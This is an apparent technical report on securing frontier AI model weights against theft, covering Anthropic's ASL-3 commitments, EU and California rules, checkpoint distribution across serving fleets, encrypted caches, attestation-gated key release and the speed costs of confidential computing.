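Anthropic states its aims for protecting weights in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The relevant tier is AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which belongs to Anthropic's own scale and is not defined as equivalent to RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, published with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, describes some of the more than 100 security controls that Anthropic had added. Employees who want access to the weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Egress limits were still "preliminary". Anthropic hoped to lower them until a thief could hardly move a model before someone noticed, and thought it might eventually have to keep weights behind an air gap.

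Anthropic requires partners that host Claude on their own clouds to apply controls equivalent to its own, including approval by several people, audit logs, integrity checks and protection against insiders. This is the most direct published statement about copies of the weights that other companies hold. It is a single table row that names no partner and doesn't explain how Anthropic checks compliance.

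The standard aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It covers criminals, hacktivists, corporate spies, terrorist organisations, and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access.

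Until May 14, 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the exclusion was narrower and covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), ASL-3 addresses the danger of large numbers of people getting a model without safeguards and using it to make weapons, which is more likely to result from people bypassing the safeguards than from a theft. Anthropic argued that the few employees who could steal the weights do not change the risk much.

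That argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but weaker for the weights' commercial or military value, because a rival needs only one insider. It also relies on there being few such people, which is uncertain when Claude is served from several clouds, because the 2025 standard doesn't make clear whether Amazon's and Microsoft's employees count as insiders. The standard lists "internal employees" and attaches its definition of insiders to those words, which suggests Anthropic's own staff. A cloud technician who steals the weights would then be an outsider, and Anthropic promises protection against the theft if the technician works for a rival's espionage team. But the definition depends on access to systems that process the weights, so it fits a technician with that access equally well, in which case Anthropic promises no protection. The two readings could differ by hundreds or thousands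 of insiders, and Anthropic did not settle the question when it restated the exclusions in February 2026.

The February report lists ten controls. Most of them protect employees' accounts and devices, or the boundaries of Anthropic's own cloud environment. One bars anyone from writing weights to storage outside that environment. Another allows only approved programs to run, but it applies to employee devices, so it should not count as protection for the serving machines. Protection also varies by model, and Anthropic did not require ASL-3 protection for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, but does not indicate which six. The February version marks a redaction on only one, the two-person rule. It is hard to know whether the controls had more weaknesses by August or Anthropic had documented more of them.

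A larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy itself. Anthropic had previously committed to keeping its models' risks acceptable whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It only recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4, for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, and it declines to commit to follow its industry recommendations alone. Its own plan for models that could automate AI research includes "moonshot" research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched those projects.

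The old standard also required Anthropic to document how a model in a partner's environment would meet every criterion. Version 3.4, the current policy, has no such clause and does not mention that copies on other companies' clouds once needed separate treatment. The requirement may still apply indirectly, because the promise to maintain ASL-3 protections links to the 2025 announcement, and the officer in charge of the policy still reviews major deployment contracts.

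### Which rules reach every copy

European law comes closest to covering model weights wherever they are stored. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 and Anthropic signed, describes one way to comply. Signatories agree to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store a model's weights, to encrypt the stored weights, to decrypt them only into temporary memory, and to use confidential computing where appropriate. They may substitute other measures that achieve the same ends.

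The register covers every copy, but the developer has to keep it. Anthropic cannot enter the Bedrock accounts, so it would have to compile those entries from what Amazon tells it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also signed the code, but for their own models. Under the code, each signatory should also define which attackers it defends against, and should include insiders. Anthropic could answer that ASL-3 covers insiders without access to the weights, though those insiders pose the least risk. The security commitments don't apply to any model less capable than one that anyone can download, so they may stop covering older Claude models as open models improve.

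California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer. The phrase presumably covers closed models already on sale, since their weights have not been published. The law sets no minimum level of security and requires no register. The developer must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so it would not have to report a theft that only helped a competitor. A cloud company that only hosts another company's model has no duties under the law for that model. Anthropic addresses SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so those documents are the ones to check against the law.

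Security certificates do cover the cloud companies, because auditors examine their data centres. But most of the standards behind the certificates predate the problem of securing model weights. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveyed the most widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the US government's NIST 800-53 catalogue of controls. It found that they do not define weights and checkpoints as critical assets and have no shared vocabulary for incidents such as model theft. Anthropic cites ISO 27001 and SOC 2 among its credentials. Both are evidence of a competent general security programme, but an auditor could award either to a data centre without asking where the weights are.

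The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and adding requirements for AI, such as treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems. It also wants operators to give their highest level of protection to the networks that manage the machines, because a break-in there can spread across a whole cluster. The analysis covers training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, which is nearly the opposite of Claude on three clouds, and leaves inference for later work. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* does address deployed models. Its advice to encrypt weights and restrict who can use them is voluntary, but would apply to any copy, wherever it is stored.

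A cloud company's obligations towards a particular copy of Claude therefore come mainly from its contract with Anthropic. The companies keep these contracts private, so the public cannot check whether Amazon must report every region that holds the weights, whether Anthropic may send auditors, or who pays if a copy leaks.

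## Sending a new checkpoint to thousands of machines

When an owner releases a new model, whoever runs each region has to copy it onto every serving machine there. A machine also needs a copy when it restarts, replaces a broken one or joins the fleet to handle extra requests. A planned release can take an hour without causing much trouble, but a replacement machine can't serve requests until it has loaded the weights, so engineers have worked hard to load them in seconds. They designed these systems for speed, mostly without considering theft.

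### One release, step by step

The outline below follows ordinary cloud practice, with details from published loading systems. Suppose a company serves the two-terabyte model from ten regions, with 200 replicas in each region and one large host per replica.

| Step | Where the weights are readable | Who or what can fetch them | What may be left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Training storage, test machines | Researchers, testers, release staff | Rejected candidates, test copies |
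| Conversion to serving formats | The conversion machine's memory and disk | The conversion job | Temporary files, unused formats |
| Encryption and copying to regions | The machine that encrypts the files | The release job | Partial uploads, backups |
| Fan-out to hosts | Nowhere, if the files stay encrypted | Every serving process | Files cached on local disks |
| Loading | Host memory, then accelerator memory | The serving process, usually the host's administrator | Copies in host memory, crash dumps |
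| Retirement | Machines still running the old version | Anyone whose permissions nobody removed | Rollback versions, old drives |

Some of these leftover copies matter much more than others. An extra copy in a host's memory adds little risk if the same intruder can already read the accelerator. A crash dump, a snapshot of memory saved when a program fails, may end up in a central debugging system that hundreds of engineers can search. That puts the weights in another trust domain, as does a backup with its own administrators or a failed drive leaving the building.

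The training checkpoint is rarely in the form a serving machine needs, so the company has to convert it. It may round the weights to save memory, and it has to split the model among the chips of each host. *InstantInfer* (2026) notes that ServerlessLLM, an older loading system, needs a separately converted copy for every way of splitting the model. The conversion job has to read the original weights, so an intruder there gets all of them before the regional protections apply.

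Preparing the checkpoint for loading is one of the easier steps to protect. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a loader that prepares its files once, in advance, on a single chip. It converts an 805-gigabyte checkpoint of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, into four pieces of 217 gigabytes each, laid out exactly as they will be in accelerator memory. An owner could do this on one closely watched machine and erase its disk afterwards. This would slow deployment little because it happens once per release.

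Copying the result to ten regions sends 20 terabytes out of the company's central store. An egress limit is meant to stop this kind of traffic, so someone has to authorize an exception for those files and destinations. At 10 gigabits per second, each region's 2-terabyte copy takes about 27 minutes. The receiving regions need no exception as long as they don't pass the model on to one another. This is a good security reason to send the model to every region from the central store, even if machines within a region copy it from their neighbours.

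Sending only what has changed would reduce the traffic. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) sends sparse updates instead of the full weights during training. Within one cluster, it updated a 30-billion-parameter model in about 12 seconds, compared with 83–89 seconds for one of the other systems tested. Consecutive training steps differ less than two commercial releases do, so the saving might be smaller for a release. A thief who already had the previous version would also need to steal only the small update to get the new one.

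Operators usually keep the old version for some time in case the new one has problems, so every region holds two models during that period. Deleting the old files may not remove backups or copies cached on hosts that were switched off at the time. If each version has its own encryption key, the owner can disable the old version's key and make all the remaining encrypted copies unreadable at once, but temporary files that somebody forgot to encrypt will still be readable.

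### Downloading centrally or copying from neighbours

Inside a region, the simplest method is for every host to download the model from the regional store. Suppose the store can send 100 gigabytes per second in total. For 200 hosts, that takes

200 × 2,000 GB ÷ 100 GB per second = 4,000 seconds

or about 67 minutes. Peer-to-peer copying uses the hosts' own network connections as well. The store sends the first gigabyte to one host, which passes it to a second host while receiving the next gigabyte, and so on down a chain. If each host can receive and send 50 gigabytes per second at the same time, the first host has the whole model after 40 seconds, and each of the other 199 finishes a fiftieth of a second after the one before it:

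2,000 ÷ 50 + 199 × (1 ÷ 50) ≈ 44 seconds

Another 200 hosts would add 67 minutes to the central download but only four seconds to the chain. The chain's figure is optimistic because one slow host would delay every host behind it.

FlashBoot measured the same effect on a rack of NVIDIA chips. When eight new copies all read from one source, each received about 105 gigabytes per second per chip. In a chain, each received about 715, which cut the time to receive a full copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2.1 seconds to 0.3.

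The Chinese developer Moonshot AI has published the tool it uses to update its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. According to *checkpoint-engine is a lightweight, decoupling and efficient weight update middleware*, the tool's page on the public software index PyPI, an update across thousands of chips takes about 20 seconds. In the page's benchmarks, broadcasting Kimi K2 took 14.4 seconds for 16 chips and only 16.0 seconds for 256. The tool broadcasts when all machines need the new weights at the same time. When a machine joins a fleet already answering requests, existing machines send it the weights from their host memory instead.

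Later systems are faster, although their times come from different hardware and do not all cover the same work:

| System | Model | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| checkpoint-engine | Kimi K2, 256 chips | 16.0 seconds by broadcast |
| SGLang, April 2026 | Kimi K2, about 1 terabyte | 53 seconds by broadcast, 7.2 by peer-to-peer copying |
| vLLM, August 2026 | Kimi K2 at two bytes per parameter, 48 eight-chip machines | 7.5 seconds |
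| FlashBoot, August 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, eight new copies | 0.3 seconds |

SGLang and vLLM are widely used open-source programs for serving models. The SGLang figures come from LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), which reports that the same update takes several minutes if it goes through disks. The vLLM figure comes from the project's own blog (vLLM, 2026). FlashBoot's time was measured with a copy already loaded somewhere in the rack. Reading the model from a cold disk took about a minute, but the loader starts early to avoid adding that delay.

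Apart from FlashBoot, these systems are used mainly for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which copies of the model attempt tasks and the trainer then adjusts the weights. The weights change after every round, and expensive chips sit idle during the update. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own models, describes sending new weights directly from the training chips to every serving replica, bypassing host memory and remote storage. This leaves fewer stray copies than transferring the weights as files, but it also gives the training cluster a direct route into the serving machines.

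A commercial release is much less urgent than a training update, so an owner has time for approvals and a slow central download. Speed matters more when demand jumps. *BLITZSCALE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows a real request log in which demand rose fivefold within two seconds. It also reports that the local disks in typical AI servers supply only 2–10 gigabits per second per chip, so a small model with 8 billion parameters takes about 13 seconds to load even at the top of that range. The network between machines runs at 100–400 gigabits per second. Fetching the weights from an accelerator in a neighbouring machine can therefore be quicker than reading them from the local disk.

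### Where speed and security conflict

A fleet can scale up fastest when each machine can load the weights from its own cache or from a nearby machine. A cautious owner would prefer few readable copies and a single supplier that checks and records every transfer. Local caches add copies, and transfers between machines bypass the single supplier.

*ServerlessLLM* (2024) caches checkpoints in several layers of storage on each server and loads them 3.6 to 8.2 times faster than two common loaders. But when Zhang and colleagues ran it on a real pattern of demand, 20–46% of load attempts, depending on the time, missed the host's memory cache and fell back on the slower disk. Raising the hit rate means caching the model on more hosts. They built BlitzScale to copy the model from running replicas instead, with only one cached copy across the cluster in case none is running. In their tests, it needed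 less than one full copy in host memory on average.

Peer-to-peer copying can therefore leave fewer spare copies than local caching. But it also makes every replica a supplier of weights. If replicas check requests less strictly than the store does, a machine that the store would refuse could get the weights from a replica.

In FlashBoot, an extreme case, the source machine publishes a 64-byte handle for the memory that holds its weights. Another machine uses the handle to map that memory as if it were its own, then reads the weights directly. FlashBoot states that the source is never involved in authorizing this access. A separate NVIDIA service controls access, and all the machines have to run as the same user. An intruder running code as that user on one machine might therefore be able to copy another machine's weights in a third of a second without the source being able to block it, but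 would still have to get the copy out of the building.

The security documentation for vLLM 0.11.1 warns that traffic between machines sharing a model is insecure by default and that operators must put those machines on an isolated network. This can work inside one region, as long as every machine on the network belongs on it, but it would be a poor basis for copying checkpoints between regions.

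The FlashBoot paper, the main text of the BlitzScale paper, LMSYS's post and checkpoint-engine's page do not discuss the theft of weights. This is reasonable because their experiments use open models that anyone can download. But BlitzScale is designed for clouds where customers also upload their own models, and a laboratory might use a tool like checkpoint-engine on weights it has not yet released. Security guidance does not address this either. The deployment chapter of RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* does not cover caches or machines that send weights to one another.

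### Encrypted caches

Most of the conflict goes away if machines store and exchange encrypted files, and need permission only to decrypt them. A serving machine can then cache the files on its own disk, or receive pieces of them from a neighbour, without being able to read them. To load the model, it requests the key from the region's KMS, decrypts the weights and erases the key from memory. The KMS checks whether the machine is entitled to the model, so the neighbour doesn't have to. Two hundred hosts starting together would send the KMS 200 small requests, a trivial amount of data compared with 400 terabytes of weights. The KMS can also require attestation before releasing the key.

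A cached file stays encrypted under the same key until someone encrypts it again, so it is slightly misleading to call such keys short-lived, as people often do. Only each machine's permission to request the key expires. Withdrawing that permission makes an idle machine's cache useless to a thief, but it does not help against an intruder who recorded the key while the machine was using it, since that key opens every copy of the file in the region. Giving each host its own key would solve that problem, but neighbouring machines could no longer share the encrypted pieces they already have. One key per region and version is a reasonable compromise.

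This arrangement has other drawbacks. A machine that supplies its neighbours has to keep an encrypted copy of the weights in addition to the readable copy in its accelerators. For the two-terabyte model, the encrypted copy would fill about two-thirds of the 3 terabytes of host memory in one recent eight-chip server, unless the machine reads it from a slower disk. If the KMS fails, existing replicas keep running, but no new ones can start. An operator could let machines hold keys for a few hours to cover outages, but an intruder would then have the same few hours to use them.

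*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to encrypt the weight files themselves. It extends Safetensors, a common format for weights, so that every tensor (a block of weights) is encrypted with its own key. A master key encrypts these keys, and a key server releases the master key only if the requesting machine meets a policy written into the file. The encryption adds only 178 kilobytes to a model with 32 billion parameters. *CryptoTensors* assumes that the attacker has the file but not the keys, and that the key server is trustworthy. The format therefore protects cached and stray copies of the file, but not weights on a machine that has already loaded the model.

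A company can save time by encrypting only some of the tensors. This makes sense if it has adapted an open model and wants to hide its changes. For a wholly secret model it looks risky, because a thief could keep the unencrypted part and try to retrain the rest.

### What decryption adds to loading time

Decryption is fast. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that one processor core could handle up to 13.9 gigabytes per second with a standard cipher. At that rate, one core would decrypt two terabytes in 144 seconds, and sixteen cores would take about nine seconds if memory were fast enough.

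Inefficient loading software can waste far more time than decryption takes. With CryptoTensors, loading an encrypted 32-billion-parameter model took 95 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for the unencrypted version in the same framework. CryptoTensors also reports timings for one 300-megabyte tensor, where decryption took only 14% of the total time and copying data in memory took most of the rest. That copying also creates extra unencrypted copies of the weights in host memory while the model loads, so a loader that copied less would be both faster and safer.

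Confidential computing adds a second round of encryption, on the link between the host and the chip. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) measured a drop from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second in transfers to one NVIDIA B300 chip. If eight chips each load 250 gigabytes in parallel without slowing one another, the transfer would take about 22 seconds instead of 4.5. Using several separate channels per chip raised the rate to 34 gigabytes per second, which would cut the time to about seven seconds.

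The default settings can be much worse than either figure. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model of about 60 gigabytes, onto a confidential B300. After they rewrote the loader, the same load took 8.4 seconds, still in confidential mode. Yin and Wang work for Phala, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both companies sell confidential computing, so they have an interest in showing that its overhead is manageable. Asad and Grunseid also left out attestation and the confidential machine's startup, which would add to these times.

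Independent evidence suggests that confidential computing noticeably slows machines that switch models often. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, repeatedly swapped three small models on one older H100 chip. The ordinary machine completed 45–70% more requests than the confidential one, mainly because it loaded models faster. A frontier model that stays loaded for days would be slowed much less.

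Loading may also be a small part of startup time. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) reports that loading takes only 5–11% of a new server's startup time and that preparing the model's code for the chip takes the longest. If loading is 10% of startup time, tripling the loading time lengthens startup by only 20%. The slowdown would be proportionally larger for Zhang and colleagues' software, which starts almost at once. For an ordinary serving stack, though, loading time is a weak reason to leave cached weights unencrypted.

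### How a machine proves what it may fetch

All this depends on the KMS and the store correctly identifying the machine behind each request. Cloud systems usually give each running program its own temporary identity. When a host starts, the cloud platform issues a signed statement of the host's account and region. An identity service checks this against a list of approved machines and gives the serving process a certificate, which might identify it as serving model A, version 3, in Frankfurt and expire after an hour. The process proves that the certificate is its own by signing a fresh challenge with the matching private key, which never leaves the machine.

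The store then lets the machine fetch model A's encrypted files in Frankfurt, and the KMS lets it use their key. Both record the request under the machine's name. If neighbouring machines exchange readable weights, as in most of the fast systems, they have to run similar checks on each other, or a central service has to issue a ticket for each transfer, naming the sender, the receiver and the checkpoint. Checking a ticket takes milliseconds, so even FlashBoot would usually have time for it.

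A certificate identifies the machine making a request but doesn't show whether an intruder has taken it over. Someone who controls a legitimate serving process can use its identity for as long as they keep control, though that identity's permissions limit what else they can reach.

A shared credential removes that limit. Suppose the company builds one permanent storage password into the serving software because this is easier than managing 2,000 identities. A thief who finds it at the weakest of the ten sites can use it in Virginia as well as in Frankfurt. Separate regional keys do not help if every regional KMS accepts the same credential. The logs show only that "the serving fleet" fetched the model, and canceling the password would prevent every region from starting new machines. In the earlier probability model, the risk of this leak moves from one site's p to q.

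An owner can also tie identities to particular models. If a hurriedly opened site serves only an older model, the KMS can refuse its machines the key to the newest one, which they don't need. An intruder there could steal the older model but not the newest. If all sites shared a credential, a break-in at any of them would expose the newest model.

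## Encrypted weights released only to verified machines: the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design

A certificate identifies the machine requesting the key, while attestation also shows which software that machine started. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes how to build an inference service around attestation.

The white paper gives principles and a reference design but no working system. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open alternative, criticises it for lacking one. The white paper's design assumes an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. It covers only inference, so a careless backup of the weights elsewhere would defeat it. The design can also hide users' prompts from the operator, but an owner can protect the weights without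 hiding prompts.

Homomorphic encryption could, in principle, let a machine compute on weights that stay encrypted throughout. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for models of this size, so something has to decrypt the weights, and their design focuses on controlling what can do so.

### Kinds of protected environment

Early TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, had little memory and needed specially written software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares physical hardware with others. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud company's software never holds, and ordinary programs run inside with few changes. But the protected area now includes a whole operating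 system, with all its flaws.

When a TEE starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Changing a single bit of that software changes the measurement. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a system for running clusters of TEEs in which the measurement covers the firmware, the operating system and the programs on top. The attestation contains this measurement and a signature that can be verified using the hardware maker's certificates.

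### From encrypted file to running model

The white paper's design has three components. A build environment produces the loader, the program that decrypts and runs the model. A provisioning procedure encrypts the model. The inference service then runs the loader in a TEE on the operator's machine.

During provisioning, the owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the KMS. The encrypted files can sit in ordinary cloud storage, since a thief would need permission to use the KMS to decrypt them. The owner should also destroy any unencrypted copies left over from training. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest training inside a TEE too, so that even the owner's staff never have direct access to the weights.

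A serving machine then gets the key in four steps:

1. The operator's host starts the loader inside a TEE and passes it the encrypted weights, which the host cannot read.
2. The loader creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and keeps the private key inside the TEE. It obtains an attestation that includes the public key and sends this to the KMS with the encrypted data key.
3. The KMS checks the hardware's signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved ones. If both are in order, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again to the loader's public key and sends it back.
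4. The loader recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The attestation must include the loader's public key because the host carries all these messages. Otherwise, a hostile host could attach its own public key to a loader's genuine attestation and receive the data key. The hardware signs the loader's public key, so replacing the key invalidates the signature. C8s also sends each machine a random number to include in its attestation, so that a machine cannot reuse an attestation from before its firmware went out of date.

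*Attestable Audits* (2025) uses a similar exchange for safety tests on a secret model, but without a KMS. The developer checks the TEE's attestation and encrypts the model directly to that TEE. This is simpler for a single test machine, but a fleet owner would have to encrypt two terabytes for every host. A separate data key avoids this because only the encrypted key, a few bytes, differs between hosts.

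### Where to keep the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS. The easiest is the cloud company's own key service, which may already be able to check that company's attestations. In their example of an attack on this setup, a thief steals the login of the model owner's AWS administrator, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and looks up which key protects them. The key's policy allows only the approved TEE to decrypt, so the thief adds their own account to the policy and then asks the KMS to decrypt, bypassing the TEE even though it works correctly.

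A two-person rule for policy changes would hinder this thief, but not an attacker who controlled the cloud company, which runs the KMS and could bypass the policy.

| Place for the KMS | Who might use the key outside the TEE | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own service | Anyone who can edit the policy, and the cloud company | Trusting both |
| The owner's server | Whoever controls that server | Building a secure KMS and reaching it over an outside network |
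| Inside the TEE | Nobody, if the hardware and code hold | Building it, and keeping the key through restarts |

Running the KMS on the owner's server keeps the key out of the cloud company's reach. According to the white paper, this eliminates the risk of policy edits, but that seems overstated, because whoever administers the owner's server could also edit the policy. The owner also has to write the code that checks attestations, and a mistake in that code could let a fake loader obtain the key.

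According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require the third place, because RAND wants the encryption key generated and stored inside the TEE. The attackers at those levels include state-sponsored groups that can bribe an administrator or break into a cloud company. If the key is in either of the first two places, such an attacker can look for a person whose login can use it, but no login can extract a key from the TEE. RAND also wants the TEE to resist physical attacks, but researchers with physical access to the machines have already broken current TEEs.

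Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key kept inside one may exist only in encrypted memory and vanish when the machine restarts. C8s handles this for its own signing key by running at least two copies of the service. A new copy proves by attestation that it runs the same software, and an existing copy then sends it the key. If all the copies fail together, the key is lost and the operator has to set the system up again with a new key.

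An owner could keep the key to the weights in the same way, but losing it would be much worse. If the owner had followed the advice to destroy every unencrypted copy, the released model would be gone. A backup of the key would prevent this but would be another thing to steal. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a possible compromise, which it uses to protect users' data. Several services each hold a share of a key, and none can rebuild the key alone. Each service releases its share only to a TEE that passes attestation.

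Even with the key inside a TEE, someone outside it must decide which measurements the KMS accepts. In C8s, the operator signs the list of accepted measurements. Anyone who stole the signing key could approve a loader that sends the weights out, which would be as bad as the policy edit in the AWS example. The owner can require several signatures and write that rule into the KMS's measured code, so no single administrator can relax it.

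### Bringing the accelerator inside

The main processor and the AI chips are separate devices, so protecting the processor's memory is not enough. The white paper describes two ways to extend the protection to the AI chips.

One option is to use accelerators with their own TEE. Ideally, the chip would attest directly to the KMS and decrypt the weights itself, and the host would only pass along data it could not read. NVIDIA's current chips instead depend on a second TEE on the main processor. The loader decrypts the weights there, the system encrypts them again for the link to the accelerator, and the accelerator decrypts them on arrival. The owner therefore has to trust two pieces of hardware, and C8s checks attestations from both.

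The other way works with accelerators that lack this support. The hardware gives the TEE on the main processor sole access to the accelerator, or the owner treats the entire virtual machine, including the accelerator, as the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator also needs other protections, such as disabled debugging features.

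A frontier model needs many accelerators, but the white paper leaves the links between them out of scope. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* that Google Cloud's confidential H100 machine has only one GPU. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, Asad and Grunseid tested eight GPUs with encrypted links between them, enough for a much larger model.

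### A loader that everyone can check

Attestation shows which program is running, but a program that passes attestation can still leak the weights, so the owner needs to know exactly what the loader does. If the service also promises to hide users' prompts, the operator and the users need to know this too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all the parties to be able to read the loader's source code. The owner loses little by sharing it, because the loader contains no secrets of its own and can run many different models.

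Reading the source code is not enough to show that a program protects the weights, because the machine runs a compiled version that may differ from the source. An intruder on the build machine could insert a few lines that send out the weights. The KMS would release the key to the altered program because the owner had approved its measurement.

A reproducible build guards against this. Anyone who builds the same source gets an identical result, so two parties can build separately and compare. The developers have to make every stage repeatable, from compiling the code to packaging the final image, because one stray timestamp would change the measurement. Reproducible builds also help an owner who does not need to convince anyone else. If two teams build the loader on separately managed machines, an attacker has to corrupt both in the same way to go undetected.

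C8s adds another check by building software inside a TEE, which signs a record linking the source code to the compiled program. If the build is not reproducible, analysts can use special tools to compare the compiled program with its source, though this is harder.

None of these methods catches a flaw in the source or in a third-party library, since every build reproduces it. The white paper advises starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs. That is good advice for a small loader, but a program that runs a large model also needs drivers and machine-learning libraries. An attacker who controls the host can send the program malformed data to look for bugs. The KMS should also refuse any TEE in debug mode, where the operator could inspect the loader's memory.

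### Running the design across a fleet

On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Jason Clinton of Anthropic as saying in 2024 that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the same Claude file. If 36,000 servers restarted within an hour, the KMS would have to release only ten keys a second, which is easier than keeping the list of approved measurements correct.

Every software update produces a new measurement, and a firmware change may too. A fleet with three types of server and weekly updates adds 156 entries a year to the list of approved measurements, and each entry describes software that can obtain the weights. If an old version has a flaw, a thief can run it on a machine they control, pass attestation because its measurement is still on the list, and then use the flaw to take the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" and advise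 owners to remove retired versions from the list.

An owner can slow the list's growth by measuring less. C8s lets a TEE's measured settings contain a public key instead of a list of permitted programs. The TEE then accepts any program signed with the matching private key, so weekly updates need no new measurement. But anyone who stole the private key could sign a malicious loader, and the attestation would look normal. Pinning exact programs is safer for weights, if the owner can keep the list current.

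Revoking a version by removing its measurement stops the KMS from releasing more keys to it, but does not erase the weights from machines that have already loaded them. C8s gives machines certificates that last only hours and checks their attestation again at each renewal, so a machine on a revoked version soon loses contact with the others. Its operator still has to shut it down. If the data key may have leaked, the owner also has to re-encrypt the stored weights with a new key.

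If the software version running across the whole fleet has a flaw, the owner must either revoke that version at once or leave the flaw open until a fix is ready. After revocation, any machine that restarts will be unable to load the model, so capacity shrinks until the fix arrives. Keeping a second, independently tested version approved for emergencies would help, although it adds another program to guard.

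Asad and colleagues designed C8s for a single cluster. If there were a KMS in each of ten regions, each would need the current list, because a thief could take a retired loader to any region that had missed the update. A signature on the list proves who wrote it but not that it is the latest version. Each KMS could reject a list more than a few hours old, but then a failure in the list's distribution system would stop new machines from starting in every region.

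When the KMS is down, new replicas cannot start. In C8s, running replicas can also fail, because the same service renews the certificates they need to communicate. If certificates last six hours and machines renew them only when they expire, at staggered times, half the fleet would lose the ability to communicate in the first three hours of an outage. Renewing certificates after three hours would give every machine at least three hours from the start of the outage before its certificate expired.

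The white paper suggests keeping the KMS offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. That could suit a restricted model on a few stable machines, but a public service that adds and replaces machines all day would need the KMS connected almost constantly.

### What it costs in speed

Published slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) measured losses of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100. The losses shrank as the machine handled longer inputs and more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200 and found that adding a layer to manage attestation did not slow inference further. Wang and colleagues at Mozilla found larger losses on an H100. Asad and Grunseid tested a wider range of workloads on Blackwell B200 chips.

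| Study and hardware | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s | 229-billion-parameter model, 1,024 tokens in, 2,048 out | About 3% |
| Same model, four B200s | Same | 1.5% |
| Same model, eight B200s | 1,024 tokens in, 256 out | 14% |
| Same model, eight B200s | 32,768 tokens in, 2,048 out | None measurable |
| One B200, unmodified serving software | 8-billion-parameter model | 34–39% |
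| One B200, adapted software | 72-billion-parameter model, ten input and output lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, one H100 | 7- and 30-billion-parameter models | 15% and 17.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, H100 | Various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |

Asad and Grunseid traced most of the loss to two causes. Each command from the main processor to a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One common serving program issued about 185 commands for each text-generation step, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Unmodified software may also make the chip wait while each new token travels back to the main processor, and moving that transfer to a background task recovers the lost time.

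The other cause is encryption on the links between GPUs, which software cannot remove. It adds the most delay while the model reads the prompt, because the chips exchange a lot of data then. A long answer spreads the delay over more tokens, so a service that writes long reports loses less than one that gives short replies. Using four chips instead of eight halved the loss and reduced total output by only 6%.

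Wang and colleagues did not examine which part of the system caused their losses, so it is unclear whether better software would have reduced them. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, higher than in the table because they divide by the slower speed, which gives the extra capacity an operator would need to make up the loss. Average response times rose by 21% for the smaller model and 27% for the larger one. The larger model also stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40.

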